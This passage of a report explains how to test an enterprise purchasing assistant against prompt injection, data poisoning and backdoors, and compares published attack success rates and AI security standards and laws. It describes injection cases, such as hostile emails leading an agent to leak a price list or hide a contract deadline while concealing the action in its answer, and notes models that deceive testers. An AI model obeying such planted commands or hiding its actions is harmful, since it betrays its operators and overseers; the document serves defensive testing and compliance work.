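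Developers now use attacks from these rounds to test new models. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from two of the 2026 rounds, covering coding, computer use and other tools. An attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in a similar test.

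For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks. Here are the results side by side:

| Model | Source | Setting | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI's own automated attacks | Average per attack | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Gray Swan's collected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
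| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Gray Swan's collected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Digital Applied | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | VentureBeat | Coding, no extra safeguards | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | VentureBeat | Graphical interface, with safeguards | At least one success in 200 attempts | 57.1% |
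| Claude Opus 4.5 | Dziemian and colleagues | Public competition | Each attempt | 0.5% |

This table is a poor basis for ranking the models. GPT-6 Astra's two rates differ by a factor of 40, and attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 either never succeeded or succeeded more than half the time, depending on its task. The 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is a share of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is about 56%.

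Repetition explains only part of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two rates. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 0.21% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 3% of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder for the model to resist. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them, which may make the models look more resistant than they are. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate fell about eighteenfold in OpenAI's test but only about threefold against Gray Swan's attacks. A buyer should give more weight to the Gray Swan figure. However, people wrote that fixed set of attacks before GPT-6 Astra's release, and an attacker who practised on the model itself might do better.

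Definitions of success also differ. In the competition, most attacks had to make the agent do something harmful and conceal it in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the concealment requirement, which gives the published 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant to a company worried about actions such as emailing out its price list, which do harm even if the agent's answer reveals them.

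Competition rates aren't estimates of how often a company will suffer a breach. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the agent's whole conversation and told them exactly which action to cause, information a real attacker would seldom have. But a real attacker may have months to spend on a single valuable target.

Claims about a model's resistance also depend on who has tested it. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark, but that doesn't make the model immune. PromptArmor, a security vendor, says its *FrontierBreach* test, built around long office tasks, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, that model would have had a perfect score on every other known benchmark.

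### Common scoring errors

Eric's experiment included a false success. An open-weight model running on a local machine had to summarise an event without revealing a made-up secret in its notes. Eric tried nine kinds of attack and one clean control, five times each. Software searched the answers for a marker phrase that the attacks told the model to print. In one run, the model refused to reveal anything but included the marker in its refusal, so the software counted a hit even though the secret hadn't leaked.

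Eric avoided the error by recording separately whether the model finished its normal task, whether the marker appeared, whether the secret appeared word for word, and whether a person reading the answer thought the attack had worked. The last check catches paraphrases of the secret, which a search for exact words would miss.

Only one kind of attack really worked, in three runs out of five. Eric is right not to call this a 60% success rate, because five runs are too few. Zero successes in five runs is even weaker evidence, because at 95% confidence the true success rate could still be as high as about 45%.

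The opposite mistake is to miss the harm by reading only the final answer. In one competition scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A hostile email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which still looks fine. For the example assistant, the tester should check the outgoing mail queue, the payment drafts and the staff task list before reading the assistant's answer.

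An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. If the simulated email tool is broken, no attack can send an email and the system gets a perfect score. AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent each hostile task as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure under attack is weak evidence of security.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large number of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but still found 63 nearly identical successes, all from one participant, that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. A team that blocked that wording could report 63 fixes after fixing one problem. Zorz also reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, so the purchasing company should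 check that any attack examples it adds to its fine-tuning data make its agents harder to hijack.

### A test plan for the example assistant

None of the published rates applies to the example assistant, because fine-tuning has changed its model and the software around it is the company's own. The company has to measure the rates on its own system.

The tests should run on a complete copy of the system with imitation mail and payment tools. The company should write down the pass criteria before testing, as Eric did, because it is easy to excuse a failure after seeing it. The numbers below are reasonable starting points for a company of this size, but no standard prescribes them.

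| Part | What the tester does | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Alters ten signed files in a copy of the purchase records, adds 50 false delivery dates, and asks staff to remove everything from one supplier | The hash check finds all ten files; the comparison with warehouse scans holds back at least 48 of the false dates; no record from the supplier remains |
| Model | Repeats the supplier-name swaps and the tests with imitation tools; runs the same injections before and after fine-tuning | No unexplained change of decision; no tool call outside the task; no clear rise in successful injections after fine-tuning |
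| Document store | Emails in 50 false supplier records, then puts the same records directly into the searchable collection | No record becomes searchable without review; no answer takes an approval or bank account from one; every answer that uses one shows where it came from |
| Live input | Makes 300 attempts at each forbidden result through emails, web pages and tool replies | No confidential price leaves and no draft has a wrong account; the assistant completes at least 95% as many tasks as it does without attacks; the detector flags at most 1% of a month's clean mail |

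A model can pass its tests and still have a backdoor with a trigger nobody tried, which is one reason to also test the controls outside the model. Testers can remove the model and send the surrounding software the worst requests a hijacked model could make, such as a payment with an account number added, an email to an unapproved address, or an answer containing an image link. The software should block every one. If a request gets through, programmers can find and fix the bug, whereas a failure by the model may be one of many that nobody can list.

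The live tests need someone who knows how the defences work and has time, perhaps two weeks, to adapt attacks to them. That person should see the system prompt and the detector's scores, and can practise on the downloaded model as a real attacker would. The 300 attempts should include at least 30 clearly different attacks, run ten times each. Repeats of one attack aren't fully independent, so 300 failed attempts are weaker evidence of protection than the 3/n rule implies. Some of the test attacks should stay out of the fine-tuning data, because otherwise the test will mostly measure whether the model remembers attacks it was trained on.

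The company can use existing attacks for some of its tests. Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment along with 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. Resisting these attacks is a useful minimum standard. Attacks that beat the strongest models are a harder test, since those that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Gray Swan doesn't publish these stronger attacks but offers to run its full benchmark on request.

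When an attack succeeds, the tester should rerun it several times both before and after the fix. Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model. If an attack works half the time, one failure after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked, but ten failures in a row would happen only about one time in a thousand if the fix had no effect.

Staff are part of the protection too. Over three months, the tester could mix ten fake notices of changed bank details with genuine mail. Staff pass if they phone the supplier about every fake notice, using the number on file. Some of the genuine mail should announce real changes, to check whether the assistant files any of them as advertising.

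A pass applies only to the system as it stood on the day of the test. The company should test again in these cases:

- After replacing or fine-tuning the model, repeat the whole plan, because any earlier result may have changed.
- After adding a tool or permission, repeat the live tests and the tests of the surrounding software.
- After changing the system prompt, the detector or its threshold, repeat the live tests, including the counts of completed work and false alarms.
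- After connecting a new source of documents or training records, repeat the tests for that source.
- After adding long-term memory, run the attacks across many sessions, since a planted note may do nothing in the first.
- After an incident, or when researchers publish an attack on a similar system, try that attack and several variations within days.
- If none of this happens for three months, repeat the live tests with new attacks.

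## What the standards and laws require

A customer, auditor or regulator who sees the company's test results will probably also ask how its protection compares with a published standard or law. Laws are compulsory for everyone they cover, while formal standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Government guidance is advice, although investigators may ask after a breach why a company ignored it. Industry lists such as OWASP's are also voluntary, and companies mostly use them to name attacks and check that they haven't overlooked any.

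As of 5 December 2026, most documents that cover poisoning, backdoors or prompt injection are voluntary, and some of the most relevant are unfinished.

### The EU AI Act

The main binding rule in Europe is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to AI systems the law classes as high-risk. The provider, roughly whoever develops such a system and sells it or puts it into service, has to make it resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Paragraph 5 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control AI-specific problems: data poisoning, model poisoning through pretrained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

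The terms "backdoor" and "prompt injection" do not appear in the article. A backdoor in a downloaded model should count as model poisoning, at least if the company trains the model further. A command hidden in an email fits fairly well under inputs designed to make the model make a mistake. A false price in a document store is harder to classify, because the article describes data poisoning as manipulating the training data.

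The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for most of the systems they cover. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring or credit scoring, and the later date applies to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

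The example assistant is probably not high-risk, because buying pumps isn't one of the listed uses. That could change if the company also used it to rate its buyers' performance, since the list includes systems that evaluate employees.

Under separate rules in the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to run adversarial tests and secure their models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model on a few years of purchase records uses far less.

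If the company operates in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the assistant, because suppliers' emails contain people's names and contact details. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. If a hidden command made the assistant email those details to an outsider, the company would normally have 72 hours after discovering the breach to notify the regulator.

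### The European standards

Article 15 sets no test or threshold for resistance to attacks. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are working out the details in a draft standard, prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). If the European Commission accepts the final version and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Companies whose systems aren't high-risk can use it too.

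The draft's definition of data poisoning is broader than the Act's because it includes data that a system uses while running or retrieves from elsewhere, so it covers the false supplier record. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection. Data poisoning and model poisoning each get two or three pages of measures, but the threats specific to generative AI share about one page. That balance seems wrong for an assistant that reads strangers' emails all day.

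The testing clause is more promising. It covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests with stated assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and red-team tests, in which people attack the system as a real adversary would. It also has sections on acceptance criteria and when to test again. However, a provider who can't reasonably use a particular technique may substitute another and justify the choice in the technical documentation. This makes sense while defences are immature, but two conforming systems could be protected to very different degrees.

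DIN, the German standards body, lists 15 July 2026 as the end of the public enquiry on the draft (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary procedure for AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive, the two bodies skip the formal vote and leave reviewers' comments for the next version. If they use this procedure for the draft, companies will get the standard sooner, but the first edition could contain mistakes that reviewers have already pointed out.

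A company that needs a finished standard now can use EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It is voluntary and free to download. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on guidelines from British and American cyber agencies and on a UK government code of practice.

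ETSI groups its requirements under 13 principles and assigns most of them to developers, system operators or data custodians. The purchasing company is all three, because it adapted a model, runs the system and controls the records. The standard marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should", so a company can claim to conform without following any of the recommendations.

To address data poisoning, ETSI requires developers who train on public data to document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. It recommends that they also record each page's address and the date they copied it, because developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", and these details let them check whether a reported attack reached their data. Developers must also check and clean data and inputs, and repeat this when they revise a model in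 response to user feedback. The repeat checks would apply to a company that retrains every quarter on the assistant's correspondence.

The standard doesn't mention backdoors by name, but two of its requirements are relevant to them. Developers must publish hashes for the model components they pass on, which lets the purchasing company verify its download. Anyone who intends to use a released model must also rerun evaluations on it, but a company could comply fully by rerunning ordinary benchmarks and still miss the backdoor.

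The ETSI standard mentions prompt injection only in its introduction. Its closest requirement is that developers and operators shall ensure their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Nobody can guarantee that a system will withstand hidden commands, and ETSI acknowledges elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. An assessor would therefore have to decide how much resistance is enough, and the standard gives no figure.

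Other requirements would help more after a malicious command gets through. The system shall have only the permissions it needs on other systems to function, and the operator shall log system and user actions. Developers and operators shall also create and test incident and recovery plans. If a developer can't resolve a threat, it shall tell the operator, and the operator shall tell the users. In that case, the purchasing company would have to tell its staff that the assistant may still follow commands in a stranger's email.

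### ISO/IEC 27090 and the NIST drafts

The international standard ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, appeared on 14 October 2026. It is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI, and it describes threats, their consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate them. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary on a specialist website, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model poisoning and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each.

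ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so it isn't designed for certification. Companies that want an ISO certificate usually get one for ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, or ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI. These two standards cover how an organisation handles its risks, but they don't set a maximum success rate for prompt injections.

The commentary criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregarding accidents and insiders. Insiders matter to the purchasing company too, because a contractor who prepares the training file could alter it. Work on the standard was also slow. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* dates the start of that work to 2022, the year before Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection.

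NIST has three relevant projects under way, none of them final. An executive order of 29 September 2026 required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST has renamed its projects accordingly but left older publications unchanged, so searching for only one of the terms will miss some documents.

The first project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay is a complete set of controls selected and adjusted for a particular purpose. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including language model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. So far, NIST has published a concept paper and an annotated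 outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. The example assistant would come under the overlays for language model assistants and single agents, which NIST has not yet published, so the company has no detailed controls to follow.

The second project, the Cyber AI Profile, will organise advice on AI under NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft, published on 16 December 2025 and open for comment until 30 January. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

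The third is a draft of a new edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, this time focused on agents. NIST (2026) released it on 9 November with a separate index of attacks on agents, and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft also describes mitigations, but its purpose is to give other standards a common vocabulary, and it sets no requirements for companies to meet.

### China

China's binding rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public but generally not assistants that only employees use. They require providers to use lawful sources of training data and improve the quality of that data.

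Two voluntary Chinese national standards have applied since 1 November 2025. GB/T 45654 covers the basic security of generative AI services, and GB/T 45652 covers data for pretraining and fine-tuning. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, had set numerical tests for training data. Reviewers had to sample at least 4,000 items at random, and at least 96% had to be free of illegal or harmful content. If more than 5% of a source was illegal or harmful, the developer could not train on that source.

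Those tests can catch a dataset full of toxic material, but they are almost useless against a backdoor. Suppose an attacker hides 250 poisoned documents among 100 million. A random sample of 4,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of them, and a reviewer might not recognise one as poisoned. Even if the reviewer did, the dataset could still pass, because the 96% pass mark allows up to 160 bad items in the sample.

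National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, is voluntary too. The committee, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, prepared it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework describes injection as inserting malicious instructions into a model's input to bypass its safeguards and make it output illegal information. The same entry warns that attackers may tamper with a model's parameters or implant a backdoor.

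Its description of poisoning is unusually complete, covering attacks on training data and, once the system is in use, on its knowledge bases, document stores, web sources or agent memory. A separate entry covers false or biased training data without mentioning an attacker. For agents, the committee also lists excessive authority, poisoned tools, and contaminated tool replies and memory. A company could use this list to check its map of inputs. The entry on injection is too narrow, though, because it leaves out commands that produce no illegal text, such as one that mails out a price list.

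A Chinese AI safety benchmark also started in July 2026. A benchmark could eventually add scores to this list of risks, but a score for producing illegal text would be of little use in judging whether an agent can be tricked into sending email.

### Japan, Russia and the Western agencies

Japan's March 2026 technical guideline is the most practical government document on hidden commands. In the annex, the country's communications ministry advises model developers to train models to rank instructions by source. It advises companies that build services on those models to screen prompts, retrieved data and outputs, label outside text, and keep passwords and database names out of the system prompt so that a leak does less harm. When the model calls a tool, software should check the type and range of each value before running the call.

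A list of forbidden words is fast but can miss new attacks, and a second model that judges the input can make mistakes and slow the system down, so the ministry suggests using both. For retrieved text, it proposes trust labels, such as "high" for government announcements and "low" for claims found only on anonymous forums. The purchasing company could similarly rate signed contracts above suppliers' attachments.

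The annex covers poisoning in much less detail. It recommends checking the document store regularly for malicious data, but training data poisoning and tampered models appear only in the chapter on image recognition. The only countermeasures there are checking that the data and the model are trustworthy. A company that followed the annex alone could build good defences against hostile emails and still fine-tune on unchecked purchase records.

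The Bank of Russia, the country's central bank, addresses its recommendations to banks, insurers, payment firms and others in finance. The published text has no date or number, but it cites a code of ethics that the bank issued in July 2025, so it was written after that. It lists 21 protective measures, including tracing where data came from and logging every request and answer. If an AI system automatically carries out payments or other critical operations, and the firm rates the risk as high, a person should be able to check and change the results.

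One of its measures could give false assurance about backdoors. The bank recommends testing a model for poisoning immediately after training, using separate test data. If the test finds poisoning, the firm should clean the training set or, if that is impossible, mix in verified data, then repeat the process until the test finds nothing. But test data without the trigger would miss a backdoor, so the firm might stop after the first round. Mixing in verified data also makes more sense against a general bias than against a backdoor, since extra clean examples did little to dilute the fine-tuning backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

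Western cyber agencies have issued joint guidance on AI data and on agents. *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, recommends recording where data came from, checking hashes and using digital signatures. It also warns about expired domains and badly timed snapshots, the two weaknesses that Carlini and colleagues exploited. The advice is sound for public datasets and purchase records, but it is voluntary and sets no maximum acceptable rate of successful attacks.

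### How the demands compare

The following table compares the main documents by task. It leaves out ISO/IEC 27090, which organises its advice by attack, and NIST's drafts, which don't yet contain final requirements.

| Document | Training data | Model | Document store | Hidden commands | Permissions | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (binding from December 2027) | Measures against data poisoning | Measures against model poisoning | Not named | Only as inputs that make the model err | Not named | General duty elsewhere in the Act |
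| CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18282 (draft) | Measures from prevention to control | Measures from prevention to control | Within its definition of data poisoning | Defined; generative AI threats share one section | Limits on the impact of a poisoned model | Poisoning, adversarial and red-team tests; acceptance criteria |
| ETSI, EN 304 223 (voluntary) | Record sources; check and clean | Publish hashes; rerun evaluations | General checks on data and inputs | Named only in the introduction | Only those needed, after a risk assessment | Before release and before deployment |
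| National Technical Committee 260, Framework 3.0 (voluntary) | Tampering and unrecorded sources listed as risks | Altered parameters and backdoors listed as risks | Tampering with stores, web sources and memory listed as a risk | Listed as a risk | Excessive authority listed as a risk | Models that deceive testers listed as a risk |
| Japan's communications ministry, annex (voluntary) | One line, under image recognition | One line, under image recognition | Screen content; restrict access | Screen, label and separate outside text | Least privilege; user approval | No pass mark |
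| The Bank of Russia, recommendations (voluntary) | Trace origins; check before training | Check integrity and authenticity | General checks on input data | Check inputs and outputs; log both | Least privilege; human check for high-risk operations | Poisoning test after training; penetration test |

The table shows why a company that follows only one document may have gaps. ETSI covers records well but hidden commands poorly, while the Japanese annex does the opposite. The Chinese framework lists the most places where poison can enter, but its list doesn't show how well a company has dealt with those risks.

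Most of these documents require a process, such as assessing threats, documenting sources or running tests. Some of ETSI's requirements are easy to verify because they leave something to inspect, such as a published hash or a log of who did what. But a requirement to test a system before deployment doesn't specify how many attacks to try or how many may succeed.

China's earlier sampling rules do set numbers, but for harmful content, not attacks. CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, which could make their standard the most useful of the group for comparing systems. The criteria could still let each provider choose its own threshold.

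A single pass mark for prompt injection would be hard to set, because the result depends heavily on the test, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. If a standard allowed attacks to succeed 1% of the time without specifying the attacks and the number of attempts, a vendor could pass by choosing an easy test. If it specified the attacks, developers would train their models to resist those in particular.

A more workable rule would require vendors to publish the attack success rate and the test conditions. Article 15 already requires providers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. A similar rule for attacks would make them state how many attempts were made, how many succeeded, what the attacker knew, and which tools the system had. Buyers could then judge the results, though smaller vendors would have to pay for more testing.

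### What certification shows

Standards can set a useful minimum even though nobody has solved prompt injection. Much of the damage in the example assistant's case would come from ordinary failings, such as an unverified download, a mail tool with too many permissions or a missing log. A standard gives the security team a reason to insist on fixing these before launch. It also helps with problems that one company can't solve alone. For example, the purchasing company can check a model's hash only if the developer publishes one, and customers who demand ETSI conformance may persuade more developers to do so.

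Standards might lead AI developers to adopt safer defaults sooner than developers did against SQL injection, even if no default for AI fixes the problem as completely.

However, a company can follow every required process and still be easy to attack. Suppose it seeks an assessment against the ETSI standard for the assistant as it was before the redesign. It can produce an inventory, a threat model, staff training records, an incident plan and a report from testers who tried a few old attacks. It can also argue that the assistant needs access to contracts and outgoing mail to handle purchasing. A lenient assessor might accept all this, yet a supplier's email could still make the assistant send out a rival's price list. The logs would record the theft but not prevent it.

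A standard can also be years behind the attacks. ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years to develop, and attackers can adapt to a new defence far sooner. A certificate, like a test result, describes a system or organisation only as it was when the assessor examined it.

CEN and CENELEC write in their draft that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the draft's measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. A vendor that presents conformity as proof of safety is therefore claiming more than CEN and CENELEC do.

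A certificate's value depends on what the assessor checked. It can be good evidence that a vendor signs its model files, keeps logs and restricts permissions, because an assessor can inspect these directly. It is weak evidence that a model will ignore the instructions in a well-written hostile email, unless the assessor also examined recent adaptive tests. Comparing how often attacks succeed against certified and uncertified systems would provide better evidence, although certified companies might also detect and report more of these attacks.

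A buyer should ask which product and version the certificate covers, when the assessor last checked it, and whether anyone tested the complete system with its tools connected. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, may cover how a vendor manages AI across the company even if no assessor has attacked the assistant it sells. If the vendor has no results from attack tests, the buyer should treat the certificate as evidence of good administration and run its own tests.

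### What the example assistant's operator can document now

The purchasing company doesn't have to wait for the unfinished standards. It can use the ETSI standard as a framework, add the entries on document stores and memory from the Chinese framework, and take its checks on outside text from the Japanese annex. Most of the evidence already exists if the company has carried out the work in the earlier sections. It should collect the following records in one file:

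- The map of inputs and connected services, with the people who can write to each one.
- The source, date and hash of every training file, along with any records that staff removed and why.
- The model's developer, exact version and hash, any conversion, and the results of the acceptance tests. If the developer documented the model poorly, the file should also explain why the company chose it anyway.
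- The rules for moving documents into the searchable store, and the name of whoever approved each one.
- Every change to the system prompt, the detector and its threshold.
- Each tool's permissions, why the assistant needs them, and who approved them.
- The test reports, including attacks that succeeded and the work the assistant failed to complete.
- The incident plan, with the name of the person who can switch off the mail tool and the date when staff last practised restoring a clean version.
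- The reasons for deciding that the assistant isn't high-risk under the AI Act, and the new uses that would require another look.

The test report should be specific enough for another tester to repeat the work. "Tested against prompt injection" is almost meaningless. A useful entry would give the date, the model version and a result such as "No confidential price left the system in 300 attempts, using 30 attacks by a tester who knew the defences."

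The file also needs a list of known weaknesses, signed by a manager with the authority to take the assistant offline. The list would include a backdoor whose trigger nobody tried, a hidden command that distorts a summary, and a false document that a reviewer mistakes for a real one. For each weakness, the manager should record what limits the damage and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The company should give staff a short version in plain language, since they will see the strange payment draft or the supplier that seems too good to be true.

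If a customer asks about compliance, the company should describe its status precisely. It can say "We assessed the assistant ourselves against EN 304 223 in December 2026" if it has done so and can produce evidence for each requirement, but "certified secure" would be inaccurate. The company should also name someone to follow the standards, because the final version of prEN 18282 or a NIST overlay for agents could require records that are easy to keep from now on but hard to reconstruct later.
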